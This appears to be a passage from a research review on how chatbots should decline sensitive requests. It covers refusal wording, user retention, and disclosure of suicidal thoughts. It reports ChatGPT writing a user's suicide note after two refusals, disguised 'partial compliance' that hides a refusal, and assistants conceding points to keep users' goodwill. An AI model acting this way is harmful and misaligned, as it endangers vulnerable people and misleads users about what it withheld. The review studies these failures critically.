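Two further rules apply whatever instructions Claude has from an operator, Anthropic's word for a business or individual that builds a product on Claude. Claude should always be willing to "tell users what it cannot help with", even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere. When someone's life is at risk, it should always refer them to the relevant emergency services or give basic safety information, even if it can't go into more detail. Suppose an airline has limited its assistant to questions about flights,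 and a passenger writes that she has swallowed a whole packet of sleeping tablets. The airline can stop the assistant from counselling her, but it can't have the assistant reply only that it answers questions about flights.

An assistant could follow all of these rules without staying engaged with the person. "I can't help with that here" is an open refusal, and the person is free to seek help elsewhere. If nobody's life is at risk, Claude could stop there.

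Askell and colleagues also count it as a fault if Claude fails to consider alternatives to an outright refusal, assumes bad intent unnecessarily, or lectures. If a user asks how to whittle a knife to kill his sister, Claude should withhold the instructions but may address his stated intent to kill her. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about the person having other support. If a user who only wants to vent asks Claude to stop suggesting professional help, it can stop as long as there are no signs of risk.

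Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained to always recommend professional help when emotions come up, even in the unusual cases where this does not serve the person, would come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself than meeting the needs" of the person it is talking to. If they are right, a compulsory referral script could make a model worse in conversations that have nothing to do with a crisis. They offer this as their present understanding and report no experiment on that rule. They also warn that Claude may not always behave as they intend, so the constitution is good evidence of Anthropic's aims but not of how users fare.

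### Attention or partial help

Some people who want assistants to stay may want them to decline the whole task but still listen, ask questions and help with whatever lay behind the request. Others may want assistants to provide whatever part of the task is safe. Ni and Yang propose only attention and support, and none of their ten steps includes a partial answer.

Askell and colleagues discuss a case that calls for partial help. They imagine 1,000 people asking which household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. Most are probably curious or worried about safety, and few would want a chatbot to ask how they are feeling. The information is also easy to find, so Claude can probably tell them what not to mix and why. It should be more hesitant if someone asks for detailed instructions for making the gas.

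The interviews point to the same difference. The man who mentioned alcohol wanted a reply about drinking and age, while the woman who proposed the listening mode wanted to keep talking. The person with the bad back whose pills run out on Friday may need facts about withdrawal more than sympathy. But when someone asks for a method of suicide, an assistant can safely provide almost nothing they ask for, so what it can still offer is mostly attention.

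The two proposals also carry different risks. An assistant that offers attention has to read the person correctly, or its sympathy may sound like agreement. One that offers partial help has to judge the information correctly. A user may try to get a harmful answer in innocent-looking pieces, and an open conversation gives them more chances to try. The assistant should also say that its answer is partial, because someone who mistakes a few warnings for complete information may be in more danger than before. The case for partial help relies on the record of harm reduction, and OpenAI's safe-completion training has a similar aim. Neither provides much evidence about whether attention alone helps.

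### What the view has to prove

Supporters of staying in the conversation after declining need to show that it changes what people do. Doing better than a bare "I can't help with that" would not prove much. A fairer comparison is a kind refusal with a well-chosen referral, after which the assistant ends the chat. If people do equally well after that, the extra conversation only adds risk.

Supporters of declining and staying also have to show that people come back after a refusal and still tell the truth. An assistant has lost most of its chance to help a user who keeps talking to it but no longer mentions the pills. If most of the people it turns away call a sister or a doctor instead of finding a worse source, the case for handing users over to someone else looks much stronger.

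Finally, staying must not do more harm than it prevents. Adam Raine's case is a warning, because ChatGPT stayed with him. Supporters can fairly answer that, by his parents' account, it stayed without declining, which is not what they propose. But they must then show that a model can keep declining and staying for months with someone who is getting worse.

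## Do the wording and order of a refusal decide whether people come back?

If the person with the bad back reads a refusal and never opens the app again, the assistant's willingness to continue doesn't help them. Researchers who have tested differently worded refusals agree fairly well that people react worst to short, unexplained ones. But most of these studies recorded an opinion that people gave just after reading a reply, and very few recorded what anyone did next, so they offer little evidence on whether a better refusal brings people back.

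### How people rate a refusal

In an early comparison, *As an AI Language Model, I Cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) tested four styles of denial: a brief one without a reason, a factual one, an opinionated one, and one that diverted the user to something else. One experiment used requests beyond the model's technical abilities, and the other used requests that a policy ruled out. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting one. The study was fairly small, with about 105 participants.

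*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 480 people in the United States each rated eight chatbot replies, for 3,840 ratings in all. Participants received a question to ask and a harmless or harmful motive for asking it. For example, someone asking how to light a fire without matches might play a camper, or a criminal who may need to burn evidence. The chatbot then showed one of five kinds of prewritten reply: a direct refusal, a refusal with a reason, a redirection to a safer related topic, a full answer, or what the researchers call partial compliance, which gives general information but nothing the person could act on.

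Every kind of refusal scored lower than a full answer. The table shows the average gap for each on three seven-point scales.

| Reply | Likely to use the chatbot again | Open about what it disclosed | Complied with the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −2.98 | −2.63 | −4.18 |
| Refusal with a reason | −2.19 | −1.10 | −3.39 |
| Redirection | −2.25 | −1.77 | −3.13 |
| Partial compliance | −1.21 | −0.94 | −1.34 |

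Partial compliance lowered future-use scores less than half as much as a direct refusal did. The assigned motive made little difference overall, though people assigned a harmful motive were less satisfied with a partial answer. It lowered their future-use scores by about 1.8 points, compared with 0.7 for people assigned a harmless motive, perhaps because those with a harmful motive had more use for the missing details.

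The first column, which people are likely to cite as evidence about whether users come back, records participants' guesses about future behaviour. The participants were paid to play a role and didn't need the answers. The questions were also mild, such as how vaccines work and what a balanced diet is good for. A chatbot that flatly refuses to discuss a balanced diet looks broken, so the experiment probably overstates the damage a flat refusal does when the request really is dangerous.

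The two experiments don't entirely agree, either. In the earlier one, redirecting the user was the style people liked. In the later one, it did no better on future use than giving a reason. The most likely explanation is that each team wrote its own alternatives, and how well an alternative works depends on how well it fits what the person wanted.

### Choosing between two replies

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, using a classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labelled replies to find the refusals. Ordinary replies won 36% of the time, and refusals that cited a technical limit won 16%. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% overall and 4% against ordinary replies.

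Wording made some difference. Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 percentage points higher, a large difference given the base of 8%. A similar increase in how closely the refusal matched the subject of the prompt added 1.6 points. Longer refusals may have done better because they gave reasons and alternatives, as Pasch suggests. But voters also preferred longer replies in general, by about 8 points. Length did not clearly help technical refusals, however, so a general preference for long text may not fully explain the result.

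Some of the penalty had little to do with wording. OpenAI's moderation software flagged only 30% of the prompts that models had refused on ethical grounds. Many of the rest were jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts, 7% on the others, and 15% on prompts about illegal activity. People seem more willing to accept a refusal when they can see why someone would refuse. When the request is a harmless joke, answering it would help more than refusing it more kindly.

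Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User Preferences for Large Language Model Refusals*, used votes from the same site to estimate how refusals affect competition between models. In their analysis, proprietary models give better replies and hold larger market shares, but they also refuse more, which lets weaker open-source models win users who send risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the proprietary ones could gain more share. These shares come from a statistical model of people's choices between replies, not from observing customers switch companies.

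Voters also see the refusal beside another reply that may contain the answer, whereas the person asking about painkillers sees only one reply. Votes are good evidence that people prefer an answer to a refusal when they can have either, but weaker evidence of how someone reacts when a refusal is all they get. They also can't show whether that person uses the app again.

### A few refusals among many answers

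Most people get refusals only occasionally, among answers they wanted. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) came closer to this situation by showing 599 people 18 questions each on subjects such as health, law and geography. The system refused none of the questions, two or four, depending on the group. Half of the remaining replies were true and half were false. When it refused, the system said only that it was unable to answer in some groups, and in others it added that it had found too little information or conflicting information.

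Giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when refusals were rare. When they were frequent, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. People liked even explained refusals less than false answers, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. This is a problem for choosing a refusal policy by satisfaction scores, because a system that makes things up would score higher than one that refuses.

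At the end, participants rated the system as a whole on 13 items, including whether they intended to use it in future. Overall scores did not differ detectably among the five groups, though people who particularly dislike uncertainty gave lower ratings to the systems that refused a few requests.

This differs sharply from the drop in expected future use that Zheng and colleagues found, and when participants were asked may explain much of the difference. Zheng's participants had just been refused by a chatbot when they said whether they would use it again. Nahar and colleagues asked about the whole system after it had answered at least 14 of 18 questions. Irritation with one reply may not much affect how people see the whole system when the rest of the session goes well. If so, a person who gets useful help from an assistant every day might forgive a clumsy refusal that would put off a newcomer.

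But the assistant in this experiment refused because it supposedly lacked information, so nobody had reason to feel accused. Failing to answer a general question about health or geography is also very different from declining something a person badly wants at a bad moment. Only one of the thirteen items in the score measured future use, so averaging could have hidden a small effect on it.

### What people did next

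Behaviour after a refusal is harder to study, because a company can't ethically answer dangerous requests at random to see who stays. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, instead used the fact that language models choose their words partly by chance, so the same model may refuse a prompt on one occasion and answer it on another. Kireyev took two large public collections of chat logs and compared conversations that began with very similar risky prompts, some refused and some answered. After adjusting statistically for the prompts' content and riskiness to make the two groups more alike, Kireyev compared how often users sent another message.

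Thirteen samples, each covering one model in one set of logs, had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

With the older open model Koala-13B, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjustment reduced that gap to about 3 points, which could have been chance. People who send risky prompts tend to leave early whatever the model replies, so a company that simply compared refused users with everyone else could blame its refusals for departures that would have happened anyway.

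Kireyev also comes closest to showing that wording changes behaviour. On one version of GPT-4 Turbo, the drop was 16.6 points after terse refusals and 9.6 after long ones. That fits the ratings and the votes, and it comes from people using a chatbot for their own purposes. However, the model itself determined which refusals were long, so it may have written more to people who were already more likely to continue. The comparison also covers only one version of one model, and Kireyev presents it only as a check that both kinds of refusal are followed by a drop.

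Who is asking also seems to matter. GPT-4o lost 7.6 points after a refusal in general traffic, but 2.9 in a sample chosen to contain more risky prompts. Perhaps people who often send such prompts expect a refusal and have learned to ignore it.

Another message after a refusal is not always a good sign. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo sample, users seemed, if anything, more likely to write again after a refusal, though the estimate was very uncertain. Kireyev found that 41% of these messages were empty, which made the model try again. Of the rest, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. Counting these users as having "come back" would be a mistake if the aim is to help them with something safer.

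All of this happened within one conversation. Studies that track whether people return days or weeks after a safety refusal are hard to find, if any exist. Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failure to make progress, and 90% followed three or fewer. But failing to understand a question about a bank transfer is different from declining to help with something harmful. The figures also leave out customers who met the same failures and kept using the chatbot.

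### The order of a human refusal

Conversation analysts study recordings of ordinary talk in detail. One of their best-known findings is that people deliver yes and no differently. A yes usually comes at once, while a no tends to come after a pause, a "well" or a few appreciative words. A reason usually follows, and often an alternative. Someone who can't help a friend move house on Saturday is more likely to say "Oh, I'd have liked to, but I'm working. I could do Sunday" than just "No."

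The delay lets the friend see a refusal coming and change the request before it is turned down. A reason such as work attributes the refusal to something other than the friendship. The offer of Sunday gives the friend something to answer. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes human refusals similarly, as part of a sequence in which people acknowledge each other's position, soften the refusal and negotiate an alternative.

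A chatbot can't really pause before a no, because the whole reply is on the screen within seconds. It can still choose what to put first. Here are two replies to the person who wants to buy painkillers without a prescription, made of the same four sentences:

- Refusal first: "I won't help you buy these without a prescription. Losing them while you're still in pain sounds hard. Stopping suddenly can bring on withdrawal, which a doctor can treat. Shall we work out what to say to the clinic before Friday?"

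- Refusal last: "Losing them while you're still in pain sounds hard. Stopping suddenly can bring on withdrawal, which a doctor can treat. Shall we work out what to say to the clinic before Friday? I won't help you buy these without a prescription."

The second refusal is closer to the order people use, since it delays the bad news. But it lets the person hope for three sentences, then ends on the refusal, after a question that is easy to miss. The first is more abrupt, but it ends with a question the person can answer. The first is probably better for a chatbot, because someone reading a finished message can't interrupt the way a friend who hears "well..." can.

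An assistant could also put a short expression of sympathy before the refusal and keep the question at the end, which may work well once. Deng and colleagues describe assistants that say they are sorry to hear the user is struggling and then immediately say that stealing is never okay. Users who see this a few times will learn to expect a refusal after sympathy.

These are guesses based on how people talk, because none of the experiments above isolated order. Both Wester and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues compared styles that also differed in content. Nahar and colleagues always put the refusal before the reason.

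### When doctors decline antibiotics

Doctors offer a closer comparison, because they often see children with coughs that antibiotics will not help. They can rule out antibiotics, recommend something else, or do both. The sociologist Tanya Stivers found that parents resist more when a doctor recommends against antibiotics than when the doctor recommends another treatment. Mangione-Smith and colleagues (2015) compared these approaches across many American consultations and found that doctors who ruled out antibiotics and also told parents what they could do for the child prescribed antibiotics the least. Parents were also more likely to give those visits the top rating.

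This supports pairing a refusal with something the person can use. It doesn't prove that the wording caused the difference, because doctors chose what to say and may have said more when the child was clearly not very ill. Parents' ratings also don't show whether they came back.

Doctors may also misjudge what parents want. *Understanding the Influence of Parent-Clinician Communication on Antibiotic Prescribing for Children* examines filmed consultations in six general practices in southern England, including 56 transcribed in detail. Parents rarely implied that they expected antibiotics, and some suggested a virus themselves. When parents did seem to want antibiotics, doctors usually didn't prescribe them. Parents and doctors may have behaved better than usual because they were being filmed, but the findings suggest that a doctor who opens with a firm no may be refusing antibiotics the parent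 hasn't asked for.

Chatbots sometimes refuse to do things that users haven't asked for. Tang and colleagues interviewed a user who was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when ChatGPT told her that it couldn't break curses for her, which she hadn't asked it to do. She wanted the assistant to ask what she meant before refusing. In a case like this, asking would help more than any rewording of the refusal.

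Medical researchers have also counted actual return visits. *Antibiotic Use for Acute Respiratory Tract Infections (ARTI) in Primary Care*, a review of research on prescribing, lists a 2009 British trial that randomly assigned practices to use an interactive booklet with parents and measured whether families consulted again. More return visits are not necessarily better in this setting, though. In *Interventions to Influence Consulting and Antibiotic Use for Acute Respiratory Tract Infections*, Andrews, Thompson and colleagues (2012) point out that frequent consultations take resources from patients with more serious conditions, and that overusing antibiotics affects how people seek care the next time they are ill.

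The same caution applies to an assistant. A plain count of returning users would score a person who comes back on Saturday to ask for a seller again as a success, and a person who doesn't come back, having been to the clinic and needing nothing more, as a failure.

### Does a kind refusal have to be disguised?

Participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment most liked partial compliance, a somewhat dishonest form of refusal. The researchers define it as a reply that seems cooperative but is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and they say it creates an "illusion of compliance". GPT-4o wrote the replies under instructions not to mention any refusal or limit, so some of their popularity may come from people not noticing that the chatbot had refused.

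The ratings fit that suspicion. Participants thought partial compliance went much further towards meeting the request than the other refusals did. They also rated it about as transparent as a refusal that gave its reason, although the chatbot had been instructed to hide its limits. They couldn't know what it had left out, so their transparency ratings couldn't detect successful concealment.

Zheng and colleagues cite research in linguistics and social psychology on how people use vagueness to handle awkward requests politely. Between people, both sides usually understand the hint. But someone who asks a chatbot where to buy pills and reads that "medicines are available through various channels and quality can vary" may just think the chatbot is not very good or, worse, that they have the full answer. They also don't learn what the assistant would help with.

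Some users notice when a refusal is disguised, and they may then start to doubt ordinary replies too. One interviewee called gentle refusals camouflage and preferred blunt ones. Anthropic's rule that Claude must not pass off a deliberately poor answer as its best would probably rule out disguised refusals, but it would allow a partial answer if Claude says it is partial.

Zheng and colleagues also examined training by having five reward models and GPT-4o, acting as a judge, score the five kinds of reply. Partial compliance often scored lowest among the refusals, while several models ranked direct refusal first when the user had a harmful motive. The researchers think these scores conflict with what users prefer and partly explain why the nine language models they tested seldom used partial compliance. They may be right about the cause, but the partial compliance replies were deliberately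 vague, so scoring them low is not obviously a fault in a reward model. The five kinds of reply did not include a partial answer that openly stated its limits. If the same models also scored that kind of answer low, it would be a clearer fault.

A refusal can be both plain and warm. "I won't point you to sellers, but I can tell you what to watch for if you have to stop suddenly" clearly refuses and still offers help. It is unclear whether people would like this as much as the disguised version. The closest response type in the experiment was redirection, and its scores for future use fell about a point further than those for partial compliance. But redirection also moved to a related topic, so either the open refusal or the change of topic could explain the lower score.

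Pasch's voting data give some reason for optimism. Replies that raised an ethical concern but still attempted the task won 27% of contests against ordinary replies, compared with 4% for ethical refusals. People apparently minded losing the answer far more than reading about a concern. But those replies often supplied much of what the user wanted, so they aren't comparable to real refusals. A better test would give everyone the same general information and, for half of them, add one sentence saying what the assistant is leaving out. If the ratings barely changed, assistants would have little reason to hide the omission.

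Warmth also matters because, as one mental health professional told Tang and colleagues, someone who already felt hopeless would probably take a refusal to mean that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Only refusing the request about the pills does nothing to prevent that interpretation, so the same reply has to offer some help.

### When the person asks again

Many people argue with a refusal or repeat the request, so the second refusal may matter as much as the first. Deng and colleagues tested five chatbots over several turns in 298 scenarios, most of them ethically difficult, with a program playing the user. One recurring failure, which they call refusal looping, is repeating a refusal word for word. In their example, the simulated user argues first that a store has insurance and then that nobody is hurt, and the assistant answers both times, "I cannot encourage illegal behavior."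 The researchers describe this as an "interactional dead end", in which the user escalates or stops while the chatbot's response doesn't change.

The finding is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the phrase suggests. In half of the conversations, the simulated user was scripted to get angrier as the exchange went on, so that anger can't count as a reaction to the repeated line. The chatbots were GPT-4o and some smaller models, all fairly old now. Another AI model labelled the failures, although human reviewers judged 92% of a sample of its labels appropriate. Real people might give up sooner than the simulated ones, or find a steady refusal reassuring.

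Repeating a refusal word for word is still worth avoiding because it ignores whatever the person has just added. If someone writes "my doctor won't see me until the 20th," the same reply doesn't address that new fact. Giving a reason each time may not be enough either, judging by the experiment in which explanations stopped helping once refusals became frequent.

Rewording a refusal each time is also risky, because the assistant may move closer to agreeing. Deng and colleagues also found that some assistants conceded points to keep the user's goodwill, agreeing for example that one broken vase "may not matter much". Others changed their position from one turn to the next without explanation.

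The obvious remedy is to repeat the refusal plainly and change the rest of the reply. If the person replies that the clinic has no appointments before the pills run out, the assistant could write: "I still won't help you find a seller. But running out on Friday is urgent, so call the clinic today and tell them that date. If they can't see you, ask who can advise you about withdrawal before then. Do you want help with what to say?" Deng and colleagues recommend roughly this kind of refusal, with a next step attached, but did not test it on real users.

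## Do people disclose less once they expect to be refused or reported?

Suppose the person with the bad back tells an assistant in one message that their doctor has stopped the prescription, the pills run out on Friday, stopping last time was unbearable, and they want to know where to buy more. The assistant declines. The person can't tell which part of the message caused the refusal, so they guess. The next evening they ask only how long opioid withdrawal lasts, without mentioning that their pills run out on Friday or that they plan to buy more. The assistant gives a decent general answer, but it no longer has any reason to warn them about counterfeit pills or suggest ringing the clinic in the morning.

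Refusals reduce candour like this only if the person connects the refusal with something they said, remembers it, and still wants help enough to come back. The assistant then has to judge the danger from what the person still discloses. After a refusal with no explanation, the person may leave out more than they need to. Explaining the refusal helps an honest person ask a better question, but it also shows someone determined to get around it what to hide next time.

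Fear of being reported could also make people disclose less. A report might lead to the involvement of a parent or the police, or to a stay in hospital, which is more serious than not getting an answer. Most of the good evidence is about reporting, and it comes from therapy and medicine.

### What people hide from therapists

Lying to a therapist about suicide is common. *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy* (Blanchard, 2017) describes an earlier survey of 547 therapy clients in which 31% said they had lied about suicidal thoughts and 10% about past attempts.

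In *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020), Blanchard and Farber asked 66 clients who had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist to write briefly about why, and about what the therapist could do to help them be honest. Seventy percent said they feared practical consequences outside therapy, mainly being put in hospital against their will, which clients thought could happen if they disclosed even mild suicidal thoughts. Shame mattered too, but less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or controlled.

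These are people's own explanations, and what they say would make them honest may not do so. Most of the clients in Blanchard's dissertation thought hiding their thoughts had made no difference to their therapy, and only a quarter thought it had hurt their progress. But clients can't easily judge this, because they never saw how the therapist would have responded to the truth.

In a much larger study, *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025) surveyed 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had thought about suicide at some point in their lives. The share who had ever hidden this from a clinician ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States. The most common kind of reason, at 35.6%, was "negative internal experiences", which presumably means feelings such as shame. Fear of being hospitalized may therefore explain more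 of the concealment among American therapy clients than among people in general, although the two teams also sorted the answers differently.

Young people seem especially worried about who else will find out. Life in Mind's *Non-disclosing youth* summarises a survey of 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional. Of these, 39% had never told the professional about these thoughts. The most common reason, chosen by 133 people, was doubt that the professional would keep it confidential. That is 26% of the whole sample, or about two-thirds of the 200 or so who had kept quiet, if only they answered the question.

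People can distort a risk assessment by leaving things out. A participant in *I just held it to myself*, a set of interviews about suicidal thoughts around pregnancy and birth, told her therapist that she had such thoughts but not how close she was to acting on them. She wanted to talk, but not to say "so much that they hospitalize you". Clinicians judge danger largely by intent and plan, which she left out. *When the clinician becomes the manager*, a theoretical paper, describes such omissions as hard to spot because the patient may keep coming to appointments, complete a safety plan and seem cooperative.

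If people disclose less, the worst outcome would be a missed emergency. *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* draws on interviews with patients who had reported no suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire and then attempted suicide within 60 days. One reason they hadn't disclosed such thoughts was fear of what would happen if they did, according to Psychiatric News' *Study Examines Why Patients May Not Discuss Suicidal Thoughts During Doctor Visits* (2018). The interviews can't show how many of the attempts a truthful answer would have prevented.

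### An experiment with confidentiality

The studies above asked people to explain themselves. *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), by Ford and colleagues, instead changed what people expected and measured the result. It randomly assigned 562 pupils at three Californian high schools to hear one of three recordings of a doctor's appointment, in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with conditions, or didn't mention it. The pupils then filled in an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

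| What the doctor said | Willing to disclose sensitive information | Willing to return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about confidentiality | 39% | 53% |
| Either promise | 46.5% | 67% |

The sensitive information concerned sexuality, substance use and mental health. After the unconditional promise, 72% of pupils were willing to return, compared with 62% after the conditional one.

This experiment is the best evidence here that people's expectations about privacy affect what they say, because the pupils were randomly assigned to hear different doctors. It also suggests that privacy is only part of the problem, since more than half of the pupils said they would still hold back after hearing a promise of privacy. However, the pupils were only saying what they would tell a doctor they had heard on tape, and no doctor refused them anything or reported them.

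An AI company that scans conversations can't honestly promise secrecy, so the conditional promise is the closest comparison. Willingness to return was ten points lower when doctors stated the limits than when they made an unconditional promise, which they can't always keep. By subtraction, it was still nine points higher than when they said nothing about confidentiality. A company that reviews some conversations might lose less trust by explaining when it does so than by leaving people to guess.

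### What people leave out with a chatbot

People sometimes tell a machine things they keep from a person. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60% of those who reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them by phone less than 24 hours later. Such thoughts can pass within a day, so some of the denials may have been true. In the other direction, Blanchard cites a college counselling centre where 13.8% of 355 clients denied suicidal thoughts on a form but admitted them when a counsellor assessed them fully. Careful questioning by a person can evidently bring out things that a form misses.

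Some people choose a chatbot because they fear how other people would react. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. A third said they feared judgment from the people they might have told. More than half had never tried a helpline. Everyone in the sample had used AI in a crisis, so the study can't show how many people in distress would prefer a chatbot. Only four described active suicidal thoughts in the episode they wrote about.

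Even so, some chatbot users hold things back. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 Americans who used general chatbots for mental health support. Ten of them withheld or disguised details to protect their privacy, not because a chatbot had refused them. *I've talked to ChatGPT about my issues last night* (2025) reports the same habit among Reddit posters, one of whom described sensitive issues in general terms and focused on the feelings involved.

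Kwesi and colleagues also found that participants wrongly believed their chats had the same legal protection as conversations with a licensed therapist. Some of people's candour with chatbots therefore rests on a mistake. If companies explain their monitoring clearly, some users will probably say less because they now know the facts, and it would be odd to count that as harm caused by the explanation.

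There is less evidence about refusals in particular. One user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed had found it easier to be honest with a language model because he didn't have to worry about what anyone would think of him. He was also the man who mentioned alcohol and, after the refusal, wondered what would happen to his information. One badly judged refusal was enough to make him worry that a model he had trusted might report him, but he didn't say that he told it less afterwards. Kireyev's chat logs show that many people repeat or escalate a refused request, but not whether they remove facts about their own danger when they do.

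The claim that refusals make people less candid with chatbots is based on interviews and forum posts. These show that people edit what they tell a chatbot, but they can't establish how often a refusal is the cause.

### What users can now expect to happen

OpenAI said in its August 2025 post *Helping people when they need it most* that human reviewers could refer imminent threats to other people to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for privacy. The next month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would be "very reasonable" to alert the authorities about suicidal minors when their parents could not be reached, according to ConsumerAffairs' *ChatGPT says it may start alerting authorities when suicide is mentioned*. He said the change was not yet final.

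By April 2026, OpenAI could notify parents who had linked their account to their teenager's if software and human reviewers detected signs of acute distress. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), parents receive only the information they need to keep the child safe and can't read the conversations.

Adults got a voluntary version in May. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how a user names another adult, who has to accept within a week. If the software later detects talk of self-harm that looks seriously dangerous, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, within an hour if they can. If they agree that it is serious, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and asking them to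 check in. The message contains no details of the chat.

In Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025), Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who specialises in suicide, predicted that "far fewer suicidal people will confide" in ChatGPT if it starts notifying the police, hotline staff or other people. One reader replied that they already warn every new health professional that they will always deny suicidal thoughts. Futurism collected angry reactions to OpenAI's policy on the police, but angry posts don't show that anyone changed what they typed. Freedenthal's prediction fits what therapy clients say about hospital. However, it concerned a general policy of notification, and a contact the user has chosen may frighten people less than the police do.

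To partly make up for missing trigger words, OpenAI's newer safeguards look for signs of danger across many messages, using short summaries of earlier safety concerns. OpenAI reported that these raised safe-response performance by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. Someone who leaves out the word "suicide" but writes about giving away the dog may therefore still get a careful reply. But the software can't use a fact the person never types, and people who learn that it connects their messages may become more guarded in all of them.

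### The case of Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old public health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) gives the fullest account of her conversations with the chatbot, which ran to nearly 1,800 pages. She had used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry, and she told Harry she was having suicidal thoughts. She was also seeing a human therapist and living with her parents, one of whom is a psychologist who studies depression. Her therapist and parents didn't know about the suicidal thoughts, and neither did her best friend, who found the log months after her death.

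ChatGPT called a user brave for telling it and gave her a list of steps, including talking to a therapist and calling 988. It refused her first two requests to write her suicide note, but on the third it wrote the note that she left for her parents.

Supporters of handing users over to a human can point out that what Laura Reiley's daughter confided to ChatGPT reached nobody who could act on it. Reiley, a journalist, thinks that without the chatbot more of her daughter's distress would have spilled over into her relationships with real people. *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Reiley doesn't believe ChatGPT caused her daughter's death, but thinks her daughter might be alive if she hadn't used it.

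People who think the assistant should stay in the conversation can point out that she told ChatGPT what she had told no human. In their view, it failed in how it responded. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for the programme, said ChatGPT should have explored why she didn't want to tell her therapist or anyone else. It could then have helped her work out what to say to them.

Both arguments depend on what she would have done without ChatGPT, which nobody can know. Freedenthal thinks it is unfair to blame the chatbot for her secrecy, because Freedenthal herself hid suicidal thoughts from everyone at 25, long before ChatGPT existed. The therapy surveys partly support this view, since therapists are fairly often unaware of a client's suicidal thoughts, with or without a chatbot. But a chatbot replies, unlike a diary, and a sympathetic reply at two in the morning may remove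 some of the pressure to tell another person. Some of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents, however, turned to other people after talking to the AI.

The case gives little support to the idea that refusals silence people. Rottenberg kept asking after two refusals, and the assistant stopped refusing. Her mother attributes Rottenberg's secrecy to shame, not fear of being hospitalized. If her mother is right, Rottenberg might not have confided in her therapist even with a promise of confidentiality.

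### Is some lost candour worth an intervention?

One reply to all this is that an emergency justifies the cost. If alerting a relative saves a life, it hardly matters that some other users become more guarded. The reply is sound for some numbers and wrong for others. Let *c*₀ be the share of people in danger who confide in an assistant that tells nobody, and *v*₀ the average good that each such disclosure does. Let *c*₁ and *v*₁ be the same quantities when the assistant may alert someone, with the harm from false alarms already subtracted from *v*₁. Alerts do more good overall when

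*c*₁ × *v*₁ > *c*₀ × *v*₀.

Suppose, for illustration, that alerts cut the number of people who confide from 50 in 100 to 30. Each remaining disclosure would then have to do at least two-thirds more good than before to make up for the loss. If private disclosures do almost no good, as Reiley's account suggests, that is easy to achieve, and even a large loss of candour is worth accepting. It is much harder if a good assistant can often persuade someone to ring a friend. The disagreement is therefore largely about *v*₀, the good a private disclosure does, and Rottenberg's case shows only how low that can be when the assistant handles a disclosure badly.

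Averages also don't show which people stop talking. Some of Blanchard's clients concealed their suicidal thoughts because they wanted to remain free to kill themselves, and they are the people for whom an alert matters most. Most people with suicidal thoughts are in less danger, and Blanchard puts the share who go on to attempt suicide at around 14%. The others would gain little from an alert but could lose a place to talk.

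The reply is most convincing when the emergency is plain. A user who writes that they have just swallowed the pills has already disclosed the danger, and calling for help can't make that message less honest. Candour is lost later, when other people hear about the call and conclude that any mention of suicide will bring one. Blanchard and Farber's clients seem to have made a similar mistake about being sent to hospital. Correcting this mistake might recover some candour without giving up the power to intervene. A student quoted in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support* was holding back from a university counsellor partly because they didn't know the state's reporting laws. Clinicians interviewed for *They’ll Talk About Everything Else… But Suicidal Ideation* tell clients in advance when they would recommend hospital and when they wouldn't. They value this practice, but the interviews can't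 show how much more their clients disclose because of it.

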